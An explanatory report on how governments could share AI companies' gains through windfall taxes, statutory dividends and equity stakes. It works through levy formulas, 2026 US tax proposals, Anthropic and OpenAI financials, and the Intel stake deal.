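# Windfall taxes, public dividends and government shareholdings as ways to share the gains from AI

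## AI gains and three ways to share them

Artificial intelligence (AI) may create a great deal of income, and a few companies may receive much of it. Governments, mostly in the United States, Britain and the European Union, are debating how the public could get part of that income. Most of the debate concerns three instruments. A windfall tax is an extra tax on profits or revenues above a set threshold, usually aimed at one industry. A government shareholding, or equity stake, makes the state part-owner of a company. A statutory dividend is a regular payment to residents, with the amount or formula set by law. Governments have used all three for decades, often with oil, gas and electricity, and most of what is known about how they work comes from that experience.

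### Who could receive the gains

An AI product passes through several companies before it reaches a customer. Nvidia designs many of the chips that do the computing. Cloud firms, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, put chips into data centres and rent out the capacity. Model developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use that capacity to train and run their models. Users, at the end of the chain, gain whenever a model does work for less than it used to cost them.

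So far, the profits from AI have gone mainly to the companies that sell the infrastructure. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that the leading developers are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States, while Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. Those five also received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

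Users also gain from AI through lower prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes aggressive price cuts at OpenAI. Money that a developer gives up in a price war stays with its customers, so a tax on AI companies' profits cannot collect it. If the price war lasted, the public would receive a good part of AI's gains through cheap services, leaving less to share through any of the three instruments.

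Still, there are reasons to expect concentration. Competing at the frontier of AI costs so much that few companies can try. Anthropic alone has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). The stock market has already become more concentrated. Eight companies with large AI activities make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026). That figure somewhat overstates the concentration in AI because it counts each company's whole value, and Apple, for example, mostly sells phones.

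Concentrated gains would affect public budgets as well as fairness. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and the law taxes capital more lightly, so Ramzanali sees a risk that the economy grows while the tax base shrinks. As of July 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence of widespread labour-market disruption caused by AI.

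### Rent, normal return and windfall

Economists distinguish a company's normal return from its economic rent. The normal return is the profit investors need to be willing to invest, given the risk, so a government that takes part of it discourages investment. Economic rent is income above what was needed to bring forth the investment or effort that earned it, so a government can take it without that effect. A windfall is a large gain that the recipient did not plan for, or that far exceeds the normal return.

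Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a data centre for a year and would accept a return of no less than 10%. The normal return is $10 million. If the centre earns $25 million, the other $15 million is rent, because the investor would have built the centre without it. If the investor had planned on $12 million and a sudden shortage of computing capacity brought in the rest, the unplanned $13 million is a windfall. Rent and windfall usually overlap, but a strong patent can bring a company years of expected rent, which is not a windfall.

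Risk makes rent harder to identify. Suppose the same $100 million goes into a new AI model that has a one-in-five chance of success and is worthless if it fails. To expect a 10% return, the investor must get back $550 million from a success, since a fifth of 550 is 110. The successful developer then shows a profit of $450 million. None of that profit is rent, though it would look like an enormous windfall to anyone who saw only the successful project. If a government took half of the profit and refunded nothing to the failures, a success would return $325 million, the expected payoff would fall to $65 million, and the investor would not have invested.

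Much of the disagreement about taxing AI developers is about that one-in-five chance of success. People who think the leading companies were always likely to succeed will see their future profits mostly as rent, while people who remember the companies that failed will see them mostly as a reward for risk. Nobody can observe the odds directly, and the winners have an incentive to remember them as long.

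### Collecting money and paying it out

Windfall taxes and government shareholdings collect money, which public dividends can then distribute. A government can use a tax, a shareholding or both, but a dividend needs one of them or another source of money to fund it. Alaska's yearly payment to its residents, for example, draws on a fund built from oil revenue. If a law promised every resident an AI dividend without naming a source, the government would have to tax or borrow later to pay for it.

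The word "dividend" causes some confusion here because it can mean a company's payment to shareholders or a government's payment to residents. A government with shares in an AI company could put the company dividends it receives into a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund) and pay residents a statutory dividend from the fund. Each step needs its own rule, and the money can be kept or diverted at any of them. For example, a young company may keep all its earnings for growth, and a legislature may spend the fund on something else.

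A share levy combines taxation with government shareholding by having a company pay a one-time tax in its own shares instead of cash. Money from taxes or shareholdings can fund public dividends, but it can also go to retraining, housing or the general budget.

### Why "AI profits" are hard to pin down

A tax needs a base, the sum to which the rate applies, and for AI developers that sum depends heavily on who calculates it. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus that a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports four results from it for the same six months, in which the company took in $16.3 billion.

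| Measure, January to June 2026 | Anthropic's result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | loss of $80.7 billion | all costs, among them a $72.4 billion charge on convertible notes |
| Operating result | loss of $693 million | the costs of running the business, including pay in shares |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of $1.6 billion | the same, without pay in shares and non-cash donations |
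| Cash from operations | inflow of $3.9 billion | cash that the business itself brought in, before spending on long-lived equipment |

The first line concerns convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss. Anthropic reported one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history largely because investors valued it more highly. AP read the filings as showing that profit was still elusive, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable, arguing that its cash flow was positive and that the notes had in effect already become shares. Mowshowitz seems right to set aside the charge on the notes, since no money left the company. But positive cash from operations is a weak sign of profit in a business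 about to spend hundreds of billions on infrastructure.

Anthropic's third-quarter results show how much the choice of tax base would matter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan attributes the change to expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin, so a tax on adjusted profit would have had a substantial base that quarter, while a tax on operating profit would have had none.

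OpenAI's position is clearer but worse. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that it took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss rises to about $13.5 billion with the $2.6 billion of pay in shares reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Dina also cautions that the two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic includes in full the sales that cloud partners make for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This would be a problem for a legislator who wanted to tax revenue, because two companies with identical sales could owe different amounts.

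The gains are also hard to tax because they are spread across several kinds of company. Developers pay cloud firms for computing, and part of that money goes on to chip makers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A tax on developers alone would miss most of the money that AI earns today, and a tax on cloud firms would have to separate their AI income from their other income.

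Investors are valuing AI companies on profits they have not yet made. Anthropic ended its first trading day, 19 November 2026, with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is roughly half the value of Nvidia and about 26 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI, which has postponed its own listing until 2027, was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A 5% shareholding in Anthropic would have been worth about $87 billion on paper at the close, in a year when a tax on its net profit would have raised nothing. But paper values can change quickly, and shortly before noon that day the shares had valued the company at $2.01 trillion.

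### From a voluntary pledge to the 2026 proposals

Researchers were working on this problem before any such valuations existed. In 2019 and 2020 a group at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away much of any extreme profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) defined a windfall more narrowly than most tax laws do, as profits that a company could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. They worried that automation would raise the incomes of the few people who own capital, and they wanted the donations to help the people it made worse off.

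The amount a company owed would depend on its profits as a share of world output. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion on its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, taxed at 1%, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, taxed at 20%, for a total of about $488 billion that year.

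Signing early is attractive because the pledge has a low expected cost while success is unlikely. If a company in 2019 had one chance in a hundred of such profits and discounted the future at 10% a year, the pledge would have cost it about $650 million in expected present value, even if the payments went on forever. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost also supports the group's legal argument, since American courts judge a company's gift by what its managers could know when they made it.

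O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxing windfalls might be better overall, but argued that a pledge needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and could send money across borders, which most taxes do not. They acknowledged an obvious weakness, that a company can look for loopholes or move its profits on paper. The pledge would also have had no effect yet. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion a year, so the first payment would fall due at a yearly profit of more than $100 billion, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is anywhere near that.

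Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, still presented the clause as a middle way between philanthropy and taxation. By 2026 the discussion had moved to legislatures and to direct talks between companies and governments:

- Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill under which a public fund would take half of the shares of leading AI companies and pay dividends, as described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).
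- OpenAI discussed handing the American government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).
- Senator Mark Kelly proposed taxes on technology profits to help workers whom AI displaces, the subject of Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).
- A bill in the House of Representatives would tax tokens, the small units of text in which developers measure and sell their models' work, and spend the money on jobs, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains.
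- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated "universal basic compute", an allowance of tokens that each citizen could use, sell or give away, which Quartz describes as a basic income that gives the AI companies a cut.

Britain has a £500 million fund that invests in domestic AI start-ups, mainly to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Any return to the public is secondary.

### Four tests

These proposals differ in many details, so it helps to ask the same four questions of each. The simplest is how much revenue it would raise, how soon, and how much of that depends on profits that may never arrive.

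The effect on investment depends on whether an instrument takes only rent or also cuts into the normal return. As the example of the one-in-five model shows, a government can cut into the normal return while believing it is taking only rent. Companies also respond before they pay anything, by investing less, investing elsewhere or reporting their profits differently.

A policy's political survival matters because AI's largest profits, if they come, may be years away. A tax that the next government repeals, or a fund that it empties, will have collected little by then, and a company that expects a tax to be repealed can wait until it is.

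The remaining test is the independence of the safety regulator, the public body that can test, delay, restrict or forbid an AI model on grounds of danger. A regulator is independent if it can decide against a company without suffering financially or politically. Senator Elizabeth Warren has warned, Quartz reports, that a government with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong reason to rescue the company in a crisis and to be lenient on safety rules in the meantime. Her warning concerned shareholdings, but a treasury that counted on windfall-tax receipts would have a similar interest, since a model that the regulator keeps off the market earns no profit to tax.

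## How a windfall tax is calculated

A windfall tax is defined by the companies it covers, the threshold above which it applies, the rate, the deductions companies can make, and the number of years it lasts. A small change to one of these can multiply a company's bill or erase it. One example is the European Union's levy on fossil fuel companies, which EU governments agreed on in October 2022. Wholesale gas in Europe averaged €123 per megawatt-hour that year, compared with €23 over the previous four years.

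### The working parts

The levy, officially a "solidarity contribution", applied to companies that got at least 75% of their turnover from activities such as extracting oil and gas, mining coal and refining oil, according to the European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025). This test is easy to apply but crude, because a conglomerate that gets 70% of its turnover from oil pays nothing, however much profit it makes from oil.

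The Council of the European Union (2022) set the threshold using a reference period, meaning earlier years whose average profit stands for a normal year. Companies owed the levy only on the part of their taxable profit that was more than 20% above their average for 2018 to 2021. The pandemic cut demand for oil in 2020, which lowered that average and made the excess larger.

The rate was at least 33%, on top of ordinary taxes, and governments could set it higher. Ireland chose 75%, according to the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish parliament.

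Deductions can matter as much as the rate. Companies can usually deduct earlier losses from later profits, but Ireland did not allow this for its levy. Governments also decide whether companies can deduct the levy from the profits on which they pay corporation tax. If they can, and corporation tax is 25%, a €100 levy reduces a company's corporation tax by €25, so the levy's net cost is €75.

The EU levy covered profits from 2022, 2023 or both, as each government chose. Since 2022 was already three-quarters over when governments agreed on the levy, companies could do little to reduce that year's tax by producing or investing less. A tax on future years gives them time to respond. Sixteen of the 27 member states applied the levy, eight used similar national measures, and three had no companies that the levy would have covered.

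### Five formulas

The EU levy is a surcharge on profit above a reference period:

> Tax = 33% × (taxable profit − 120% × average profit in the reference period)

A company whose annual profit averaged €10 billion in 2018–21 and reached €20 billion in 2022 had a threshold of €12 billion. It owed at least €2.64 billion, which is 33% of the €8 billion above the threshold.

A government can also drop the threshold and tax all the profits of one industry:

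> Tax = rate × taxable profit

Britain's Energy Profits Levy on oil and gas producers, introduced in 2022, is a tax of this kind. At a rate of 33%, the same company would owe €6.6 billion under such a tax. The calculation requires no estimate of profit in a normal year, but the tax falls on the normal return as well as on any windfall.

Britain plans to replace that levy with a permanent one on revenue above a price threshold, the Oil and Gas Revenue Levy:

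> Tax = 35% × (price − threshold price) × quantity sold

The thresholds are currently $90 for a barrel of oil and £0.90 for a therm of gas, and they will rise each year with consumer prices, according to the accountancy firm KPMG. The new levy will start when the old one ends, on 31 March 2030 or earlier if the government decides. A producer that sold a million barrels in a month at $110 would owe $7 million, even if it made a loss, because its costs are not part of the formula. It also could not deduct the levy from its profit for corporation tax.

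In 2022 the Council of the European Union set a price threshold of €180 per megawatt-hour for electricity from wind, solar, nuclear and some other generators. Governments took all revenue above the threshold, or 90% of it if they preferred. They could also set a higher threshold for generators whose own costs exceeded €180, and any price threshold is likely to need a similar adjustment.

A one-off charge taxes gains that companies have already made. Britain imposed one in 1997 on utilities that earlier governments had privatised, on the grounds that the state had sold them too cheaply:

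> Tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit after the sale − sale price)

The tax took 23% of the difference between a company's estimated value and the price at which the state had sold it. The estimated value was nine times the company's average annual profit over up to four years after privatisation, with nine used as a rough ratio of share price to earnings. A utility that the state sold for £1 billion, and that then made £200 million a year, had an estimated value of £1.8 billion and owed 23% of the £800 million difference, or £184 million. Because the sale and the profits were both in the past, no company could reduce its bill by changing its behaviour.

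The last design taxes a project only after its investors have earned a set rate of return. Economists call it a resource rent tax, and Australia applies one to offshore petroleum. The tax office keeps a running balance for the project:

> Balance = last year's balance × (1 + set return) + this year's net cash flow
>
> Tax = rate × balance, if the balance is positive

Early spending makes the balance negative, and the shortfall grows every year at the set rate, like a debt that the project owes its investors. Once the balance turns positive, the government taxes it and resets it to zero. After that, the government taxes everything the project earns.

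### One AI developer under all five formulas

Suppose an AI developer loses $2 billion in its first year, then $4 billion, $6 billion and $8 billion in the next three. In its fifth year, it makes a profit of $30 billion on revenue of $60 billion. For simplicity, its cash flow equals its profit, and every tax on profits has a rate of 33%.

The developer owes nothing under any tax on profits for the first four years, even if investors already value it at hundreds of billions of dollars. In year five it could owe anywhere from zero to $57.5 billion.

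| Formula | Amount the government taxes in year five | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Reference period, earlier losses ignored | $30 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Reference period, earlier losses deducted | $10 billion | $3.3 billion |
| All profits of the industry | $30 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Price above $10 per million tokens | nothing | nothing |
| Price above $5 per million tokens | $10 billion | $3.5 billion |
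| One-off charge on past gains | $250 billion | $57.5 billion |
| Return above 10% a year | $5.7 billion | $1.9 billion |

In the reference period the developer lost an average of $5 billion a year. A threshold of 120% of that average would be a loss of $6 billion, making the "excess" $36 billion, which is more than the developer earned. The Council of the European Union avoided this by counting any negative average as zero. All of the developer's later profit still counts as "excess" under that rule, so for a company that began with losses, a reference-period tax is the same as a surcharge on all its profits. Here both come to $9.9 billion.

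An established rival that had averaged $25 billion in the reference period would have a threshold of $30 billion, so it could earn the same $30 billion and owe nothing. A tax copied from the EU levy would therefore fall hardest on newcomers, while companies like Alphabet and Microsoft could earn a good deal of AI profit without owing the tax, because their profits were already high.

Loss offset matters more to this developer than the threshold does. The EU regulation left the definition of taxable profit to national rules, so a country that let the developer deduct all $20 billion of earlier losses would collect $3.3 billion. A country using Ireland's terms, with no offset and a rate of 75%, would also comply with the regulation and would collect $22.5 billion.

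A price threshold needs a price that everyone can observe, and AI has none. Oil of a given grade is much the same whoever sells it, and traders post its price every day, but a million tokens from a small model are a different product from a million tokens from a frontier model. Developers also give large customers discounts and sell subscriptions that have no price per token. Even the unit is open to dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asking how anyone would identify one token.

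In the table's example, the developer sells 10 quadrillion tokens at an average of $6 per million. With a threshold of $10 per million, it owes nothing in its best year, and with a threshold of $5, it owes $3.5 billion. Legislators would have little to guide them in choosing a threshold. Oil companies make their windfalls when prices jump, but an AI developer could make its largest profits while prices fall and sales grow. A price threshold would miss those profits.

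The one-off charge has a similar problem, because nobody sold the developer at a price that legislators could use. The nearest equivalent is the $20 billion investors put in. Subtracting that from nine times the year-five profit, or $270 billion, leaves a gain of $250 billion and a tax of $57.5 billion, nearly twice the year's profit. If legislators instead used the average profit for years two to five, which is only $3 billion, the gain would be $7 billion and the tax $1.6 billion. The company also doesn't have enough cash to pay the larger bill. Senator Sanders's one-time tax would avoid that problem by collecting shares instead of cash.

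The rate-of-return tax works best for a developer with a history like this one. With a set return of 10%, the developer's balance is −$22.1 billion after four years, and adding the set return takes it to −$24.3 billion in the fifth. That year's $30 billion profit raises the balance to $5.7 billion, so the developer owes $1.9 billion in tax. If it made another $30 billion in year six, it would owe tax on the whole amount, or $9.9 billion. With a set return of 25%, it would owe nothing until year six.

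This design still does not account for projects that fail. The $100 million model with a one-in-five chance of returning $550 million has an expected payoff of $110 million. A 33% tax on returns above 10% would take $145 million from a success and give nothing back after a failure, which would cut the investor's expected payoff to $81 million. The government could prevent this by taxing only returns above a far higher rate, or by refunding failed projects the tax value of their losses. Neither is likely to be popular, because voters would see the higher threshold as a tax break for successful projects and the refund as a payment to failed ones.

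### How profits slip out of the tax base

This calculation assumes that the developer declares the full $30 billion in its home country. Suppose it moves ownership of its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pays the subsidiary $20 billion a year for a licence. Its profit at home falls to $10 billion, and a 33% surcharge collects $3.3 billion instead of $9.9 billion.

Tax authorities usually require related companies to charge each other market prices. This works fairly well for oil, and Britain's new levy will revalue sales between related companies at the market price. But there is no market in exclusive rights to frontier models, so the tax authority would have to argue about the price with the company, which alone knows what the model is worth. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a higher global minimum tax for the most profitable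 companies, which would reduce the incentive to shift profits to a low-tax subsidiary. Many countries would have to act together, and the paper cites weak international coordination as one of the problems behind its proposal.

Large companies also mix AI income with other income. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that "AI-ness" is hard to define. They ask, for example, whether the electricity behind a search engine counts as AI use when the search results later become training data. A coverage test like the EU's 75%-of-turnover threshold would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but leave out a company that gets 15% of its revenue from AI, even if that 15% were larger than either developer's total revenue.

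The Sanders bill sets a lower threshold. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. That would include the large technology companies, but a tax on profits would then have to separate their AI profits from their other profits. If an AI model chooses which advertisement a user sees, somebody has to decide how much of the advertising profit comes from AI, and the company would make the first estimate.

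A third way to reduce the tax is to deduct the cost of computing equipment. American law lets companies deduct the full cost of much of their equipment in the year they buy it, under a rule called 100% bonus depreciation. Suppose the developer's $30 billion is its profit before the cost of $25 billion in new chips. If it had to spread that cost over five years, it would deduct $5 billion in year five and owe $8.25 billion. If it deducts the full cost at once, it owes $1.65 billion. Under a permanent tax, the company would mostly just pay the difference later, because it would have nothing left to deduct for those chips. If the levy lasts only a year or two, it may never pay the difference.

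Breaks like this one help explain why large technology companies pay so little tax. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with the statutory rate of 21%.

Still, there is a good economic argument for immediate deduction. At a tax rate of 33%, deducting a $100 investment saves $33, so the investor has really put in $67. If the investment returns $110 a year later, the investor pays $36.30 in tax and keeps $73.70, which is exactly 10% more than $67. The investor keeps the full normal return, and the tax falls only on profit above it, as a windfall tax is supposed to.

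Two Democratic senators have proposed ending bonus depreciation for data centres, Ron Wyden in a white paper and Mark Warner in a bill. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, responded that taxing the resulting profits would capture AI's gains better, and that both proposals could push data centres abroad. Ending bonus depreciation would raise money sooner, but some of it would come out of the normal return.

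### The AI tax proposals of 2026

Most of the AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 fall on the use of AI, and few target rent. A tax on use applies whenever a company sells or runs a model, even if it earns less than the normal return. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on tokens falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, while a tax on a true windfall would not discourage use. They add that such windfalls are hard to capture and that any real revenue may be years away.

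Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in the House on 6 August 2026, is the most detailed of the use taxes. Its starting formula is:

> Tax = the larger of 2% × value of tokens and 3% × AI revenue

The revenue side includes certain deals between related companies, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. This would make it harder to avoid the tax by moving sales to a subsidiary. The starting rates apply while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or less, and they rise as unemployment rises. For the invented developer in year five, the revenue side gives $1.8 billion and the token side $1.2 billion, so it would owe the larger amount, $1.8 billion. It would also have owed tax in each loss-making year in which it had sales.

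In a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said the tax uses two measures because companies might otherwise avoid it by redefining the token. The tax is based on tokens once they are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue. That could easily happen to a company that gives much of its service away, if the law counted free use. PolicyRisk describes a tax on tokens "processed", while the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens that companies sell. This difference in wording would greatly affect the tax owed on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of free users.

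Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because there may be no seller to tax. Under Casar's bill, the company that runs such a model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax office would probably struggle to establish that, because a company that hired nobody for two years could give many other reasons.

Casar defends taxing use because it would grow with unemployment, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. Critics answer that businesses buy AI to make other things. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that taxes on AI's inputs, such as chips and data centres, accumulate at each stage of production and become a hidden tax on final products. A token tax has the same problem when businesses buy the tokens. Economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood offer a possible compromise in Brookings' *Future tax policy*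 (2026), which separates final AI services from productive investment. A tax limited to final services would avoid this accumulation, but it would also exempt most of the business use that Casar wants to tax.

Taxes on revenue also take the largest share of profit from the companies with the least rent. The invented developer keeps half its revenue as profit, so a 3% revenue tax takes 6% of that profit. The same tax would take 60% of the profit of a competitor with the same $60 billion in sales and a 5% profit margin.

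Senator Mark Kelly's bill to create an AI Horizon Fund combines both approaches. It would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use (measured by the data that models generate), and AI companies' "excess profits". Roll Call reports that Kelly introduced the bill in September without co-sponsors and that his office did not provide a revenue estimate. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would repay over time. Of the three taxes, the profits tax is the one that could capture rent, but this depends on how the bill defines "excess". Measuring profits against a reference period would cause the same problem as it did for the invented developer.

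Other proposals would apply the tax at different points in the chain. Senator Brian Schatz planned a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Axios reporting cited in *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Wyden's white paper proposes taxing the gross receipts of data-centre operators. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres above one megawatt. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. One advantage of taxing electricity is that utilities already meter it.

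| Proposal | What it taxes | Rent or use | Does a loss-making developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | tokens or AI revenue | use | yes |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue | use | yes |
| Kelly | advertising revenue, AI use, "excess profits" | both | yes, on use and advertising |
| Wyden | data centres' gross receipts | use | yes, if it runs data centres |
| Salinas | data centres' electricity | use | yes, if it runs data centres |
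| Sanders | half of a company's shares, once | ownership | yes, in shares |

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, objects to all of these taxes. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), he argues that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere, possibly to China. That concern applies more to taxes on data centres and electricity, which a company can avoid by building abroad, than to a tax on sales to American customers.

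One clear advantage of taxes on use is that they would raise money now. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 3% tax on that, Casar's starting rate, would have raised roughly $810 million, while a tax on their operating profits would have raised nothing.

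## How a government acquires and holds shares

A company with no profit to tax can still have valuable shares, so a government that wants part of AI's gains early can try to become a shareholder. Shares entitle their owner to part of what the company pays out, and usually to votes. A government can buy them, take them in exchange for grants it has already promised, receive them as a gift, or collect them as a tax. These routes differ mainly in who pays for the shares.

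### Buying shares

When a government buys shares at the market price, taxpayers bear the cost. Suppose the American government had borrowed $87 billion to buy 5% of Anthropic at the close of its first trading day. The new debt would have equaled the value of the shares, so the public would have been no richer. The market price already includes the profits investors expect, including rent, so a buyer pays the existing owners for the rent it hopes to share. The public gains only if the shares later return more than the government's borrowing costs.

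A government that buys shares early pays less for them, but it also loses money on the companies that fail. China has invested this way for more than a decade through state-backed venture funds. Among Chinese AI firms that had received both state and private venture money, 71% received the state money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service.

An American agency needs legal authority to acquire shares, and the Trump administration has found it mostly in existing laws. The American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* lists the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act (which subsidises chip factories) and loans that agencies turned into shares. The federal government now has stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). These companies include the rare-earth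 producer MP Materials and several chip and quantum computing firms. CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026) describes the purpose of such investments as securing supplies of critical materials and technology, and sharing profits with the public was not the main aim.

The rights that come with purchased shares depend on what the buyer can negotiate. Chinese state investors often get a say in company decisions. In the United States, the administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. It required the share as a condition of approving the company's merger with Nippon Steel and paid no money for it.

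### Converting grants: the Intel deal

In August 2025 the American government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel using $8.9 billion in grants that it had already promised the company but not yet paid. Of this, $5.7 billion came from the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Department of Defense. Under the agreement, which Intel announced on 22 August, the government would receive 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price.

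To get its Intel shares, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim, or share profits from, $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid the company.

President Trump said the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion, while Intel called the same deal an $8.9 billion investment. Both descriptions are defensible. If Intel would have received the grants anyway, the government got the shares for free and Intel's other owners gave up a tenth of the company. If Intel might never have received the grants, the government paid something for the shares.

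Intel's directors had some reason to worry about losing the money. Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, summarises court documents that WIRED had reported on. According to Intel's notes of a call, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro told the company's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, he also said that rejecting the offer would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

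The documents come from a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, who alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The court has scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026. Whatever the court decides, the case shows other boards that shareholders may sue if directors give the state a stake in the company.

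The government has no board seat at Intel and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with the board on shareholder matters, with limited exceptions. It received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%.

The stake has been profitable so far, but its value has varied widely. The shares were worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). On 2 July Trump said the government had made "60 or $70 billion". By November the paper gain was about $15.5 billion on an investment of $8.9 billion.

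A government can use this route only with companies to which it owes or has lent money. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out that the Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act, and that a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress.

### A donation: OpenAI's offer

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, Altman first raised the idea of a government stake in 2025, and OpenAI could contribute shares to such a fund. On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make Americans partners "in this revolution".

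In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares, though a person familiar with the talks described them to Axios as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. By early December neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced a deal or published any terms.

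If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, its existing owners would bear the cost because their stakes would shrink. A company with 100 shares would have to issue about 5.3 more to give the government 5%, and an investor with 10% would then have 9.5%. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the gift would be worth $62.5 billion, or roughly $180 per American. Senator Sanders estimates that a fund with half of the leading AI companies' shares could pay about $1,000 per person every year.

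A company can offer the government shares without a law, but the government would need one to accept and use them. The American Action Forum explains that Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how the agency could sell them and spend the proceeds. Trump ordered plans for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but an executive order cannot do all of this. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, administration officials have discussed putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund or in "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that a 2025 tax law created.

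The government would pay nothing for donated shares, but OpenAI might still expect something in return. When the offer became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. The Decoder, like Senator Warren, raises the prospect of a government rescue. Nobody has said whether the shares would carry votes, which a donor has considerable power to decide.

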